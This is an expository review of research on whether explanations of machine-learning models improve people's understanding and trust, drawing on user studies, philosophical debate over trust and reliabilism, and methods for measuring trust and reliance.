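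The last two flats tested whether people would notice a large mistake. One was an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted $1,516,000, without accounting for how unusual such a flat is. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. The other was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 although the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. For this flat, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the prediction, but people without any model estimated the price more accurately than people with one.

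| Experiment | People | What was new | Followed the visible two-feature model more than the hidden eight-feature one? | Corrected the price of the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No | Less when weights were visible |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | No | Less when weights were visible |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No | Equally well |
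| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual flats | Not compared | Less when weights were visible, but only without the warning |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. People moved no further for the visible two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature one. It also made no difference whether the hidden model's predictions were labelled "Model" or "Human Expert".

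Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the strange number of bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the unusual combination removed the disadvantage. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each flat on its own, which may have had the same effect.

The experiments tested only lay people and one kind of model. People with the two-feature model could see six features that it ignored, and may have thought its predictions too crude to follow. The results still undermine the popular use of feature count as a measure of interpretability, because having fewer features helped people predict the output of a model whose workings they could see but did not help them catch its mistakes.

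Visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the odd flats after noticing how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom. They were looking for faults, while the participants were estimating prices.

### Explanations that did not improve predictions

The flat-pricing model was simple enough to show in full. Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks with 32 students who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

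The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy rose or fell after they saw explanations. Before seeing them, people averaged 69.7% accuracy in forward simulation and 63.1% in counterfactual simulation.

| Explanation | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor: conditions under which the output rarely changes | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary: steps towards a case with a different output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
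| Prototype: a similar known case | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data instead, LIME improved accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, and nothing else had a clear effect. Both gains are uncertain because the researchers made 20 such comparisons, and one in 20 would reach this level of significance by chance if no explanation worked.

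The margins of error in the forward test were about 9 to 12 points either way, so the study cannot rule out moderate benefits. Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned, because they could not look back at the examples. But seeing the same examples a second time could have raised scores even without explanations, so the lack of improvement is stronger evidence that the explanations did not help.

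One review shows how an explanation can fail. The network rated the review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help students with the altered one.

An explanation could also fail this kind of test because it is false. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, avoided that problem by using a classifier that simply adds up a positive or negative score for each word. Their explanations accurately showed the sizes of those scores in a heat map or a bar chart. Two hundred people studied 20 example sentences, predicted the classifier's output for new ones, and rated how predictable it seemed.

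People who saw heat maps found the classifier more predictable than people who saw bar charts, although both showed the same information. The format made no significant difference to how often they predicted its output correctly, and neither format led to more correct predictions than no explanation. However, both formats left out whether a word counted as positive or negative, which a reader would need to know to predict the output.

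Some participants had a version of the classifier with random noise added to the word scores. They predicted its output less accurately but found it just as predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own judgement of whether a sentence was positive, and so felt they knew what the classifier would do. People who trusted the classifier more tended to predict its output less accurately when the analysis accounted for their other ratings, but this does not show that trust caused the errors.

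### The illusion of understanding

Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate how deeply they can explain the way everyday things work. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* gives zippers and speedometers as examples, and adds that people can expose the illusion by trying to write the explanation down.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who read Shapley values. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the risk. The predictions came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 did so online. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points, and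 the online group's average changed as follows:

| After | Average rating (online group) |
|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| Studying them with Shapley values | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many answers were right | 3.64 |

The online participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. They had learned something, but less than they thought, and 72% of them gave a lower rating at the end than just after studying the explanations. Their confidence fell only after they saw their test results. In the moderated group, which spent more time on each step, ratings had already fallen from 4.60 to 3.95 when people tried to write down how the model worked.

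The experiment does not show that Shapley values caused the illusion. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any, and the rise to 4.75 may partly reflect the extra time they spent with the model. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so it is unclear how much the explanations improved real understanding. But the results show that a questionnaire handed out right after an explanation would have overstated how well people understood the model. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions by the students.

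### Data scientists and their tools

Experts can overestimate their understanding too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine models that predicted people's incomes. Some examined an additive model using its curves, and the others examined a boosted-tree model using SHAP charts. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find, mostly faults planted in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so predicted income jumped at 38.

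On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect, could not say why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Caruana, one of the researchers, had used the same kind of graph to find the asthma problem. A jump in income at 38 is easier to explain away than a graph showing that asthma lowers risk, which a doctor has a strong reason to object to.

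A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether the content of the charts mattered. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few people in either group voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use, with no significant difference between the groups. Kaur and colleagues report that more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model on the basis of nonsensical charts.

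People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately and found the work less demanding than people who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were wrong. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, though only for these two software packages and for people who already work with machine learning.

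## Why understanding should lead to trust, and what else could

Suppose an explanation helps a loan officer at Ana's bank correctly understand how the loan model behaves. The officer still might not trust the model more, and might have no good reason to. People who expect understanding to lead to trust often don't say why it should, and their reasons can be quite different.

### Five reasons trust might rise

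Warranted trust falls when the model gets worse. One way to test a reason for trust is therefore to imagine the model getting worse and ask whether trust based on that reason would fall too.

| Why the user might trust the model more | Would this trust fall if the model got worse? |
|---|---|
| The user can foresee its outputs | Only if the user also knows which outputs are right |
| Its reasons agree with expert knowledge | Often, if the explanation is true of the model and the experts are right |
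| The user can contest its decisions | Only if successful complaints reveal the model's faults |
| The user feels in control | Only if the user can override it and can tell when to |
| The explanation is fluent and persuasive | No |

A clerk who has noticed that a model rejects everyone from one district can predict those rejections, but that does not make them right. Being able to predict a model's outputs is a good reason to trust it only if the clerk can also judge whether those outputs are right, and so knows in advance where the model will fail.

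Expert knowledge supplies some of that judgement. Grote cites research by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these models relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A radiologist who learned this would rightly trust them less.

An expert's approval is weaker evidence than an expert's objection, because a reason can sound sensible and be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that this belief was false. Objections can be mistaken too. Grote points out that when a model responds to a part of an image that clinicians ignore, they may be unable to tell whether it has picked up an artefact or a real pattern that nobody had noticed.

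If Ana can contest her refusal, she has a reason to trust the bank's procedure, but not necessarily the model, since a bank that decided by lottery could also hear appeals. Appeals can affect the model's quality if the bank learns from them. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that complaints can improve a system over time, and that people normally use explanations to make sure they change the right thing.

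Users can also feel in control when they are not. The doctors in Lahav and colleagues' experiment became more confident when they could change a patient's features, although doing so did not show them whether the risk score was right. A language model can also write a fluent, convincing justification for any answer it is given, including a wrong one.

### Relying without checking

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) examine what it would take for explanations to lead to trust. They define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, where monitoring is anything a user does to check an output, such as discussing it with a colleague or looking for bias in the training data. In the fullest form of trust, the user believes that the model is trustworthy and therefore relies on it with less monitoring.

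Ferrario and Loi describe four doctors who use the same medical model:

| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds to believe the model is trustworthy | Has used it many times and knows its error patterns | Thinks it is reliable as long as someone catches its obvious errors |
| Has no such grounds | Likes its interface, or has heard colleagues praise it | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

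Only the doctor at the top left has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi think explanations should produce. In their account, an explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the user's belief that the model is trustworthy and that belief leads the user to check less.

They doubt that explanations do this for a model's users. Test results show how often the model is right, but an explanation of one diagnosis does not. Reading explanations is also a form of monitoring, so by this definition a doctor who studies a saliency map before accepting a diagnosis trusts the model less than a colleague who accepts the diagnosis straight away.

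Ferrario and Loi argue that although developers may use explanations to find and fix a model's faults, tests of the improved model, rather than the explanations, then justify trusting it. Users need not know how the developers found the faults. Ferrario and Loi also see no justification for checking an explainable model less than an opaque one that has performed well on many more cases, and more varied ones.

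They reach a different conclusion about patients, who have to trust a doctor and a model working together. Suppose a dermatologist disagrees with a model about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The model is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the pixels that most influenced the model's prediction lie far from the lesion. The dermatologist overrules the model, and the patient is better off. Patients can therefore trust medical AI partly because they can rely on doctors to question it.

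Test results for a particular doctor working with a particular model are hard to collect, and a hospital is unlikely to publish them. Ferrario and Loi suggest that patients can instead treat the doctor's access to explanations as a rough sign of reliability.

The argument about users depends heavily on the definition of trust, and one of the four doctors is a problem for it. The doctor who justifiably checks little has learned the model's error patterns and discussed its internal logic with the engineers, which sounds a lot like understanding. This doctor might stop checking the model on clear photographs but keep checking it on blurred ones. Ferrario and Loi could answer that separate tests on clear and blurred photographs would justify the same policy. That is true, but someone has to think of running those tests, and they may get the idea from an explanation.

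The argument about patients needs evidence that explanations help doctors catch errors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, holds that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and models more accurate together. But in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the weights of a model that priced flats were often worse at correcting its largest mistake, so explanations will not necessarily have this effect.

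### Designing for trustworthiness

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, give three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust:

- The person already trusts the system as much as possible.
- The explanation reveals a problem with the system.
- The person cannot understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system.

They add that in some experiments explanations did leave trust unchanged or reduce it.

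Whether lower trust counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants. An explanation that reveals a fault is useful to a society that wants people to trust reliable systems and distrust unreliable ones, but not to a company that only wants more customers. Kästner and colleagues therefore advise designers to aim for trustworthiness first. Designers have far more control over how well a system works than over users' attitudes, which also depend on advertising, past experience and friends' opinions. A trustworthy system is also likely to do less harm, even if few people trust it. For example, a racist risk score is more dangerous in a courtroom than a fair one, regardless of how much the judge trusts either. People who trust a faulty system may also stop trusting it when it fails.

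Their definition of trustworthiness has two parts. A system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if

1. it works properly in that context, and
2. the person would be justified in believing so, if they came to believe it.

Because of the second part, trustworthiness differs from person to person. A new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Under the more usual definition, it would be equally trustworthy to both.

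Kästner and colleagues argue that accurate explanations can help meet the second condition, because people who understand a system can better judge whether it works. This is plausible, but good test results could also give the oncologist a justified belief. The argument shows that explanations can be a source of justification, but not whether they are necessary.

Rudin, too, defends readable models without promising that they will increase trust. In her view, a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to. A judge might reject the rule list for predicting arrests because it treats young men and young women differently.

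### Trust that rests on a record

People also trust many things they do not understand. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine depends on this. As Grote summarises the argument, medicine and deep learning both produce powerful tools before anyone knows why they work, and explanations based on incomplete knowledge often mislead. London would therefore test models as researchers test drugs, preferably in randomised trials. A hospital that chose a less accurate model because it was easier to explain could harm patients, for instance by missing diseases the better model would have found.

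Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a related view called computational reliabilism. They hold that doctors are justified in believing a model's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow that process. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence could show that it is reliable:

- Its results match known solutions and experimental data.
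- Its results do not depend on some accident of how its developers built it.
- Similar methods have a history of success, and people know where they failed.
- Experts have evaluated it.

Durán and Jongsma do not think this evidence alone justifies treating a patient. An algorithm might reliably detect that a premature baby is at higher risk of infection. Doctors could accept that prediction and still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

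They also argue that doctors who cannot follow a model need a second program to explain it, and then need a reason to believe that program. This is a fair objection to anyone who accepts a heat map because it looks convincing. It is much weaker against a readable model, which needs no second program, or against an explanation method that researchers have tested on models whose workings they know.

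Durán and Jongsma write that transparency is not always necessary, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Ferrario and Loi think the first statement fits the theory better. Grote finds the theory too vague to apply because it doesn't specify how accurate or robust a medical model must be. By its formal definition, a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor could count as reliable.

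*Beyond transparency* (2025), a later defence of computational reliabilism, considers an algorithm that classifies people as criminals. It argues that transparency would justify believing the algorithm's verdict on a suspect, whereas a reliabilist would judge the algorithm unreliable. Buijsman describes a version of this case in which a system scores criminality from photographs of faces. The system might do well on a test of accuracy, but experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. A supporter of transparency could accept Buijsman's point, because the experts can object to the use of facial structure only if they know that the system uses it. Seeing how a model works also does not commit anyone to believing its output.

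Philosophers still disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify trust. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that we can trust unexplainable systems if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Fan replied that such systems don't qualify for trust because they are opaque. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

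### Shen's argument, step by step

Shen makes the most explicit case that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It starts from a ladder of access to a model. At level 0, people do not know that the model exists. At level 1 they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2 they can run it at will, and at level 3 they can also see and understand how it works. The argument then goes as follows:

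1. People trust a model to do something in particular, such as predict repayment equally well for men and women. This is the contract.
2. They can state the contract precisely, by specifying the cases the model will face, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success.
3. Judging whether the model deserves trust then means estimating a probability: P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour).
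4. Anyone with level 2 access can gather this evidence by running the model on whatever cases they choose.
5. Level 2 access is therefore sufficient for judging the model, and interpretability is not necessary.
6. Interpretability without the ability to run the model is not sufficient when the model or the contract is complex. Programmers test long programs as well as reading them, and for some programs there are questions about their behaviour that nobody can answer without running them.

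The last step is the easiest to accept but matters least in practice. Shen acknowledges that people who can see inside a model can almost always run it too.

The fourth step is more doubtful. Running a model produces an output but not the correct answer to compare it with. Ana's bank could run her application a million times without learning whether she would have repaid the loan. Shen acknowledges that gathering enough evidence can take enormous effort. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random applicants would miss it about 90% of the time, while someone reading a short scoring table might notice it in a minute.

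Writing the contract can be just as difficult, because nobody can list every way a model might be unfair, as Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out. Shen agrees that explanations are useful here, since someone may recognise a kind of unfairness before they can define it. But Shen thinks developers should first define what they want and then build a model to meet that definition.

Shen also finds explanations especially useful for exposing faults. One classifier had learned to recognise chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the pictures. Anyone who knows this can predict, without further testing, that it will do badly on sauce without a spoon. By contrast, dozens of sensible-looking reasons would not establish that a classifier works well. Another drawback is that users have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model.

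The argument applies to people who can run the model, such as the bank. Ana can't run it, so she has to trust the bank as well. Shen treats trust between people as a separate problem and uses nuclear weapons as an example. One country may be sure that another's weapons work without trusting how it will use them. Similarly, an accurate loan model gives Ana little comfort if she suspects the bank built it to do something unfair.

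### When a good record misleads

Records reflect the conditions in which they were collected. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory has raised the risk in one postal district, so when a scan is ambiguous, the model correctly diagnoses a serious cancer in patients who live there. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still makes the same diagnosis, so some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

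The hospital may not notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. An explanation might raise suspicion sooner, because a doctor who saw that the postal district had swayed the diagnosis, and who knew that the factory had closed, would have a reason to doubt it.

They also question the comparison with drugs. Doctors used aspirin long before they understood how it works. But aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Grote adds that trial results often carry over to new patients better for drugs than for models, which can fail even in another hospital in the same city. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images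 because of poor lighting.

A record can also measure the wrong thing. For example, the pneumonia model predicted low risk for asthma patients because they had been getting intensive care. London's approach addresses this by testing a model on the decision it will support. Grote credits London with insisting that trials measure patients' health as well as the accuracy of predictions.

Buijsman objects that reliabilists measure the model instead of the decisions people make with it. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people who had help from a model much more accurate than they were did no better at spotting deceptive hotel reviews, mostly because they stuck to their own answers. This shows that an accurate model is not enough to improve decisions, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short, and recommends giving opaque models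 a supporting role, so that people can explain their final decisions without explaining the model.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that designers have to take this into account. A model that doctors refuse to use helps no patients. But the doctors' preference gives patients no evidence that the interpretable model is reliable.

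### Where each side is strongest

Relying on a track record is most justified when success is easy to define, errors show up quickly and conditions stay much the same. Shen gives the example of a heart patient who checks their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker and gradually learns to trust the device. The patient has good grounds to stop checking, and a diagram of the circuit would give them little more reason to trust it.

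Lending is a harder case because the bank finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether Ana, whom it refused, would have. Its record could look excellent even if it refused many people who would have repaid. The case for explanations is strongest here, because a loan officer who can see why the model refused Ana may find a fault that the record doesn't show. If the officer finds nothing wrong, the bank still needs evidence about whether refused applicants would have repaid, which it could get by lending to a random sample of them.

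## Measuring trust

Researchers who report that an explanation raised trust in a model may mean that people rated the model higher on a questionnaire or that they followed its advice more often. These two measures can give different results, and neither shows whether the model deserved the trust.

### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) suggests asking, at a minimum, whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice.

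The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report that became a journal article in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system".

Jian and colleagues built the scale by asking 120 people how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or to distrust, then having 30 people compare the most relevant words with one another. Each statement on the scale represents a group of similar words. For example, "The system is deceptive" covers "lie", "phony" and "cheat". For automated systems, the words' trust and distrust ratings had a correlation of −0.95, so they concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. Many researchers therefore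 reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 ratings into a single score.

That correlation is about what words mean. Nobody in the study rated a system, so the correlation does not show that someone who trusts a system cannot also distrust it. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale, says it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements during the scale's development.

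Scharowski and colleagues did test them, with 1,485 people who each watched two videos, one of a system working well and one of a system working badly. One video showed a self-driving car, which either drove safely or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The other showed a chatbot, which either answered simple questions correctly or made claims such as that the sky is brown. A single scale fitted the ratings badly. Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted them better, though still not well by one of the three criteria. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so each accounted for only about half the variation in the other.

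A single score can hide this difference. A loan officer who has never used a model and has no opinion of it yet might answer "not at all" to all 12 statements. After reversal, the five distrust ratings become 7s, and the average is 3.5. A second officer trusts the model with ordinary applications but strongly distrusts it with unusual ones. This officer gives 5 to every trust statement, 7 to three of the distrust statements and 6 to the other two, which also averages 3.5 after reversal.

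Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. They acknowledge that the split could also arise because all the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two groups of statements and could not rule out this explanation either, but they still consider the scale fit for use with AI. For studies that measure trust repeatedly, they offer a version with only three statements, about whether people have confidence in the system, find it reliable and feel able to trust it.

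Newer scales count different things as trust. The one in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has four parts, including emotional trust and perceived risk. The one in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) has three, including "transparency-grounded trust". A part like that could mislead researchers who study explanations, because an explanation might raise its score by making the model seem more open, without changing people's confidence in the model's answers.

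### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the model's output. Agreement also counts cases where the person would have made the same decision alone. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) therefore prefers a stricter measure, the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications before seeing the model's answers, agrees with it on 70, and then switches to the model's answer on 12 of the other 30. Agreement is 82%, but the officer switched in only 40% of the disagreements.

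For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the officer first puts Ana's risk of default at 20%, and the model puts it at 60%. If the officer settles on 30%, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. Other final estimates would give these weights:

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | What the officer did |
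|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.25 | Moved away from the model |
| 20% | 0 | Ignored it |
| 40% | 0.5 | Went halfway |
| 60% | 1 | Adopted its estimate |
| 70% | 1.25 | Went beyond it |

The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the model's. If the officer had started at 55%, a five-point change would have given a weight of 1 or −1, depending on its direction. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) therefore left out cases where the two estimates were less than 15 points apart. A mean weight of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the model's estimate, or from one in which half the people copied the model and half ignored it.

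Schmidt and Biessmann instead measure trust by dividing the information transfer rate between people's answers and the model's outputs by the rate between people's answers and the correct ones. A ratio above 1 means that people's answers follow the model more closely than the truth. The same average response time appears in both rates and cancels out, so the ratio doesn't reflect how long people take, although Schmidt and Biessmann say it does. A person who happens to make the same mistakes as the model would score above 1 without having relied on it.

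### When ratings and behaviour differ

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, notes that higher trust does not necessarily bring more reliance, and that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. A loan officer who trusts a model completely may never switch to its answer, because the two always agree. Another officer who has little trust in the model may still follow it, because checking an application takes an hour or because they have even less faith in their own judgement.

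McGrath and colleagues found that scores on Jian's scale strongly predicted whether people intended to use a system they had read about in a short story. But they did not observe anyone using one, and they point out that social pressure or practical difficulty can stop people from acting on their intentions.

The choice of measure should therefore depend on the claim. A hospital can ask doctors whether they feel comfortable with a model, but to find out whether the model changes treatment, it has to watch what they do. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers risk confusing trust with reliance, and titles can add to the confusion. Ahn and colleagues' title refers to trust, but their main measure was weight of advice, which measures reliance.

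### Testing whether trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines trust as warranted only if it would change with the model's trustworthiness. Suppose a company builds an accurate model and gives it a polished interface. Doctors who trust the model because of the interface are right that it is accurate, but their trust is unwarranted, since they would still trust the model if it became less accurate.

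The definition suggests a test in three steps:

1. Measure people's trust in the model.
2. Make the model better or worse, and leave everything else alone.
3. Measure trust again. The more it has followed the change in quality, the more of it was warranted.

To study explanations, researchers can run this test with and without them. These invented ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Good model | Damaged model | Fall in trust |
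|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| With explanations | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

A study that used only the good model would correctly report that explanations raised trust by 0.9 points, but it would miss that people who saw explanations hardly noticed when the model failed.

How much trust falls depends on how obvious the model's faults are. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, but users could easily spot errors about things everyone knows, such as the colour of the sky. The result shows that the questionnaire can detect a difference in quality, but it doesn't show that users would notice a faulty loan model.

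Trust can also fall for the wrong reason. Ahn and colleagues cite Lu and Yin's finding that people with little feedback often judge a model by how much it agrees with them. If people are usually right, a damaged model will disagree with them more often and lose their trust, as it should. But on a task where people are often wrong, an improved model could also lose their trust, because it would disagree with them more often.

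### More agreement, worse decisions

Suppose loan officers accept 80% of a model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. There are only two possible answers, so an officer who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, and an officer who rejects a right answer gives the wrong one. For 100 applications, the results depend on how good the model is:

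| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right 80% of the time** | | | | | |
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 | 74% | 64 + 10 = 74% |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 4 | 88% | 72 + 4 = 76% |
| **Model right 60% of the time** | | | | | |
| Without explanations | 48 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 20 | 68% | 48 + 20 = 68% |
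| With explanations | 54 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 8 | 86% | 54 + 8 = 62% |

Agreement rises with both models, but decisions improve with one and get worse with the other. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, and people accept a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones,

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here the explanations raise *a* by 0.1 and *b* by 0.3, so they help only if 0.1p > 0.3(1 − p), that is, if the model is right more than 75% of the time.

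Even with the better model, the explanations did not help officers tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 30 points to 10. Decisions improved only because the officers accepted more answers from a model that was usually right, and they would have been correct more often, 80% of the time, if they had accepted every answer. Readers can see this when a study reports the two acceptance rates separately instead of only overall agreement.

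Ahn and colleagues defend measures that ignore whether the model was right. They argue that a measure combining people's choices with the model's accuracy can change because of either, and that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which predictions will be wrong. If a model is much better than people, always following it may even be the best policy. These are good reasons to use weight of advice to measure how much a model influenced people, but weight of advice doesn't measure whether that influence did any good. Ahn and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure.

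### Design choices that change the result

A person can trust a model only if something can go wrong for them when they rely on it. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. The paper examines seven text datasets that researchers use to test explanations. In one, the average example is 16 tokens long, so people can find the answer themselves in seconds and do not depend on the model. Only two or three of the datasets combine a task that takes considerable effort with a bad outcome if the answer is wrong.

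Paying people for accuracy creates a stake, though usually a small one. Ahn and colleagues asked people how likely it was that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Each of ten predictions earned up to 50 cents:

payment = $0.50 × (1 − (outcome − prediction)²)

The outcome is 1 if the couple matched and 0 if not. Someone who always answered 50% would earn 37.5 cents per answer, so skill could add at most 12.5 cents. That is a real incentive, but far less than what a doctor or a loan applicant has at stake.

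Several other choices affect what a study can find:

- **A group without explanations.** These people should see the same model's output. If researchers compare people who get predictions and explanations with people who get neither, they may credit the explanations with the effect of the predictions.
- **A model that makes mistakes.** If every answer in the test is right, accepting everything is the best strategy, and an explanation that discourages checking will look helpful. Ahn and colleagues' model was about 79% accurate.
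- **Feedback.** People who learn the outcome after each decision can judge the model by its record, and those who do not must go by something else. Users of a weather forecast get feedback within a day, but a loan officer may wait years.
- **Repeated use.** A single rating after one session records a first impression. Trust may change once people have seen the model fail.

Ahn and colleagues varied two of these choices together. They assigned 1,511 people to six groups. Each group saw no explanation, an explanation of the whole model, or an explanation of each prediction, either with or without feedback. Participants first made the predictions alone, then revised them with the model's help.

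Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's lets researchers calculate the weight of advice, but it can also change how people behave. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, for example, seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its inflated price, but not when they had first estimated the prices themselves.

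## Whether explanations raise trust

Explanations raise people's trust in a model a little on average, but in some experiments they had no effect or lowered it. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

### What a correlation of 0.196 means

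A correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² = 0.038). If half the people in an experiment got explanations, this would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two halves. A random person with explanations would then trust the system more than a random person without them about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

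The confidence interval is narrow because it describes the average over all the studies, while single studies vary much more. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation in results (the heterogeneity) to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in a new study would usually lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. A company that adds explanations to its model could therefore see almost no change in trust, or about twice the average effect.

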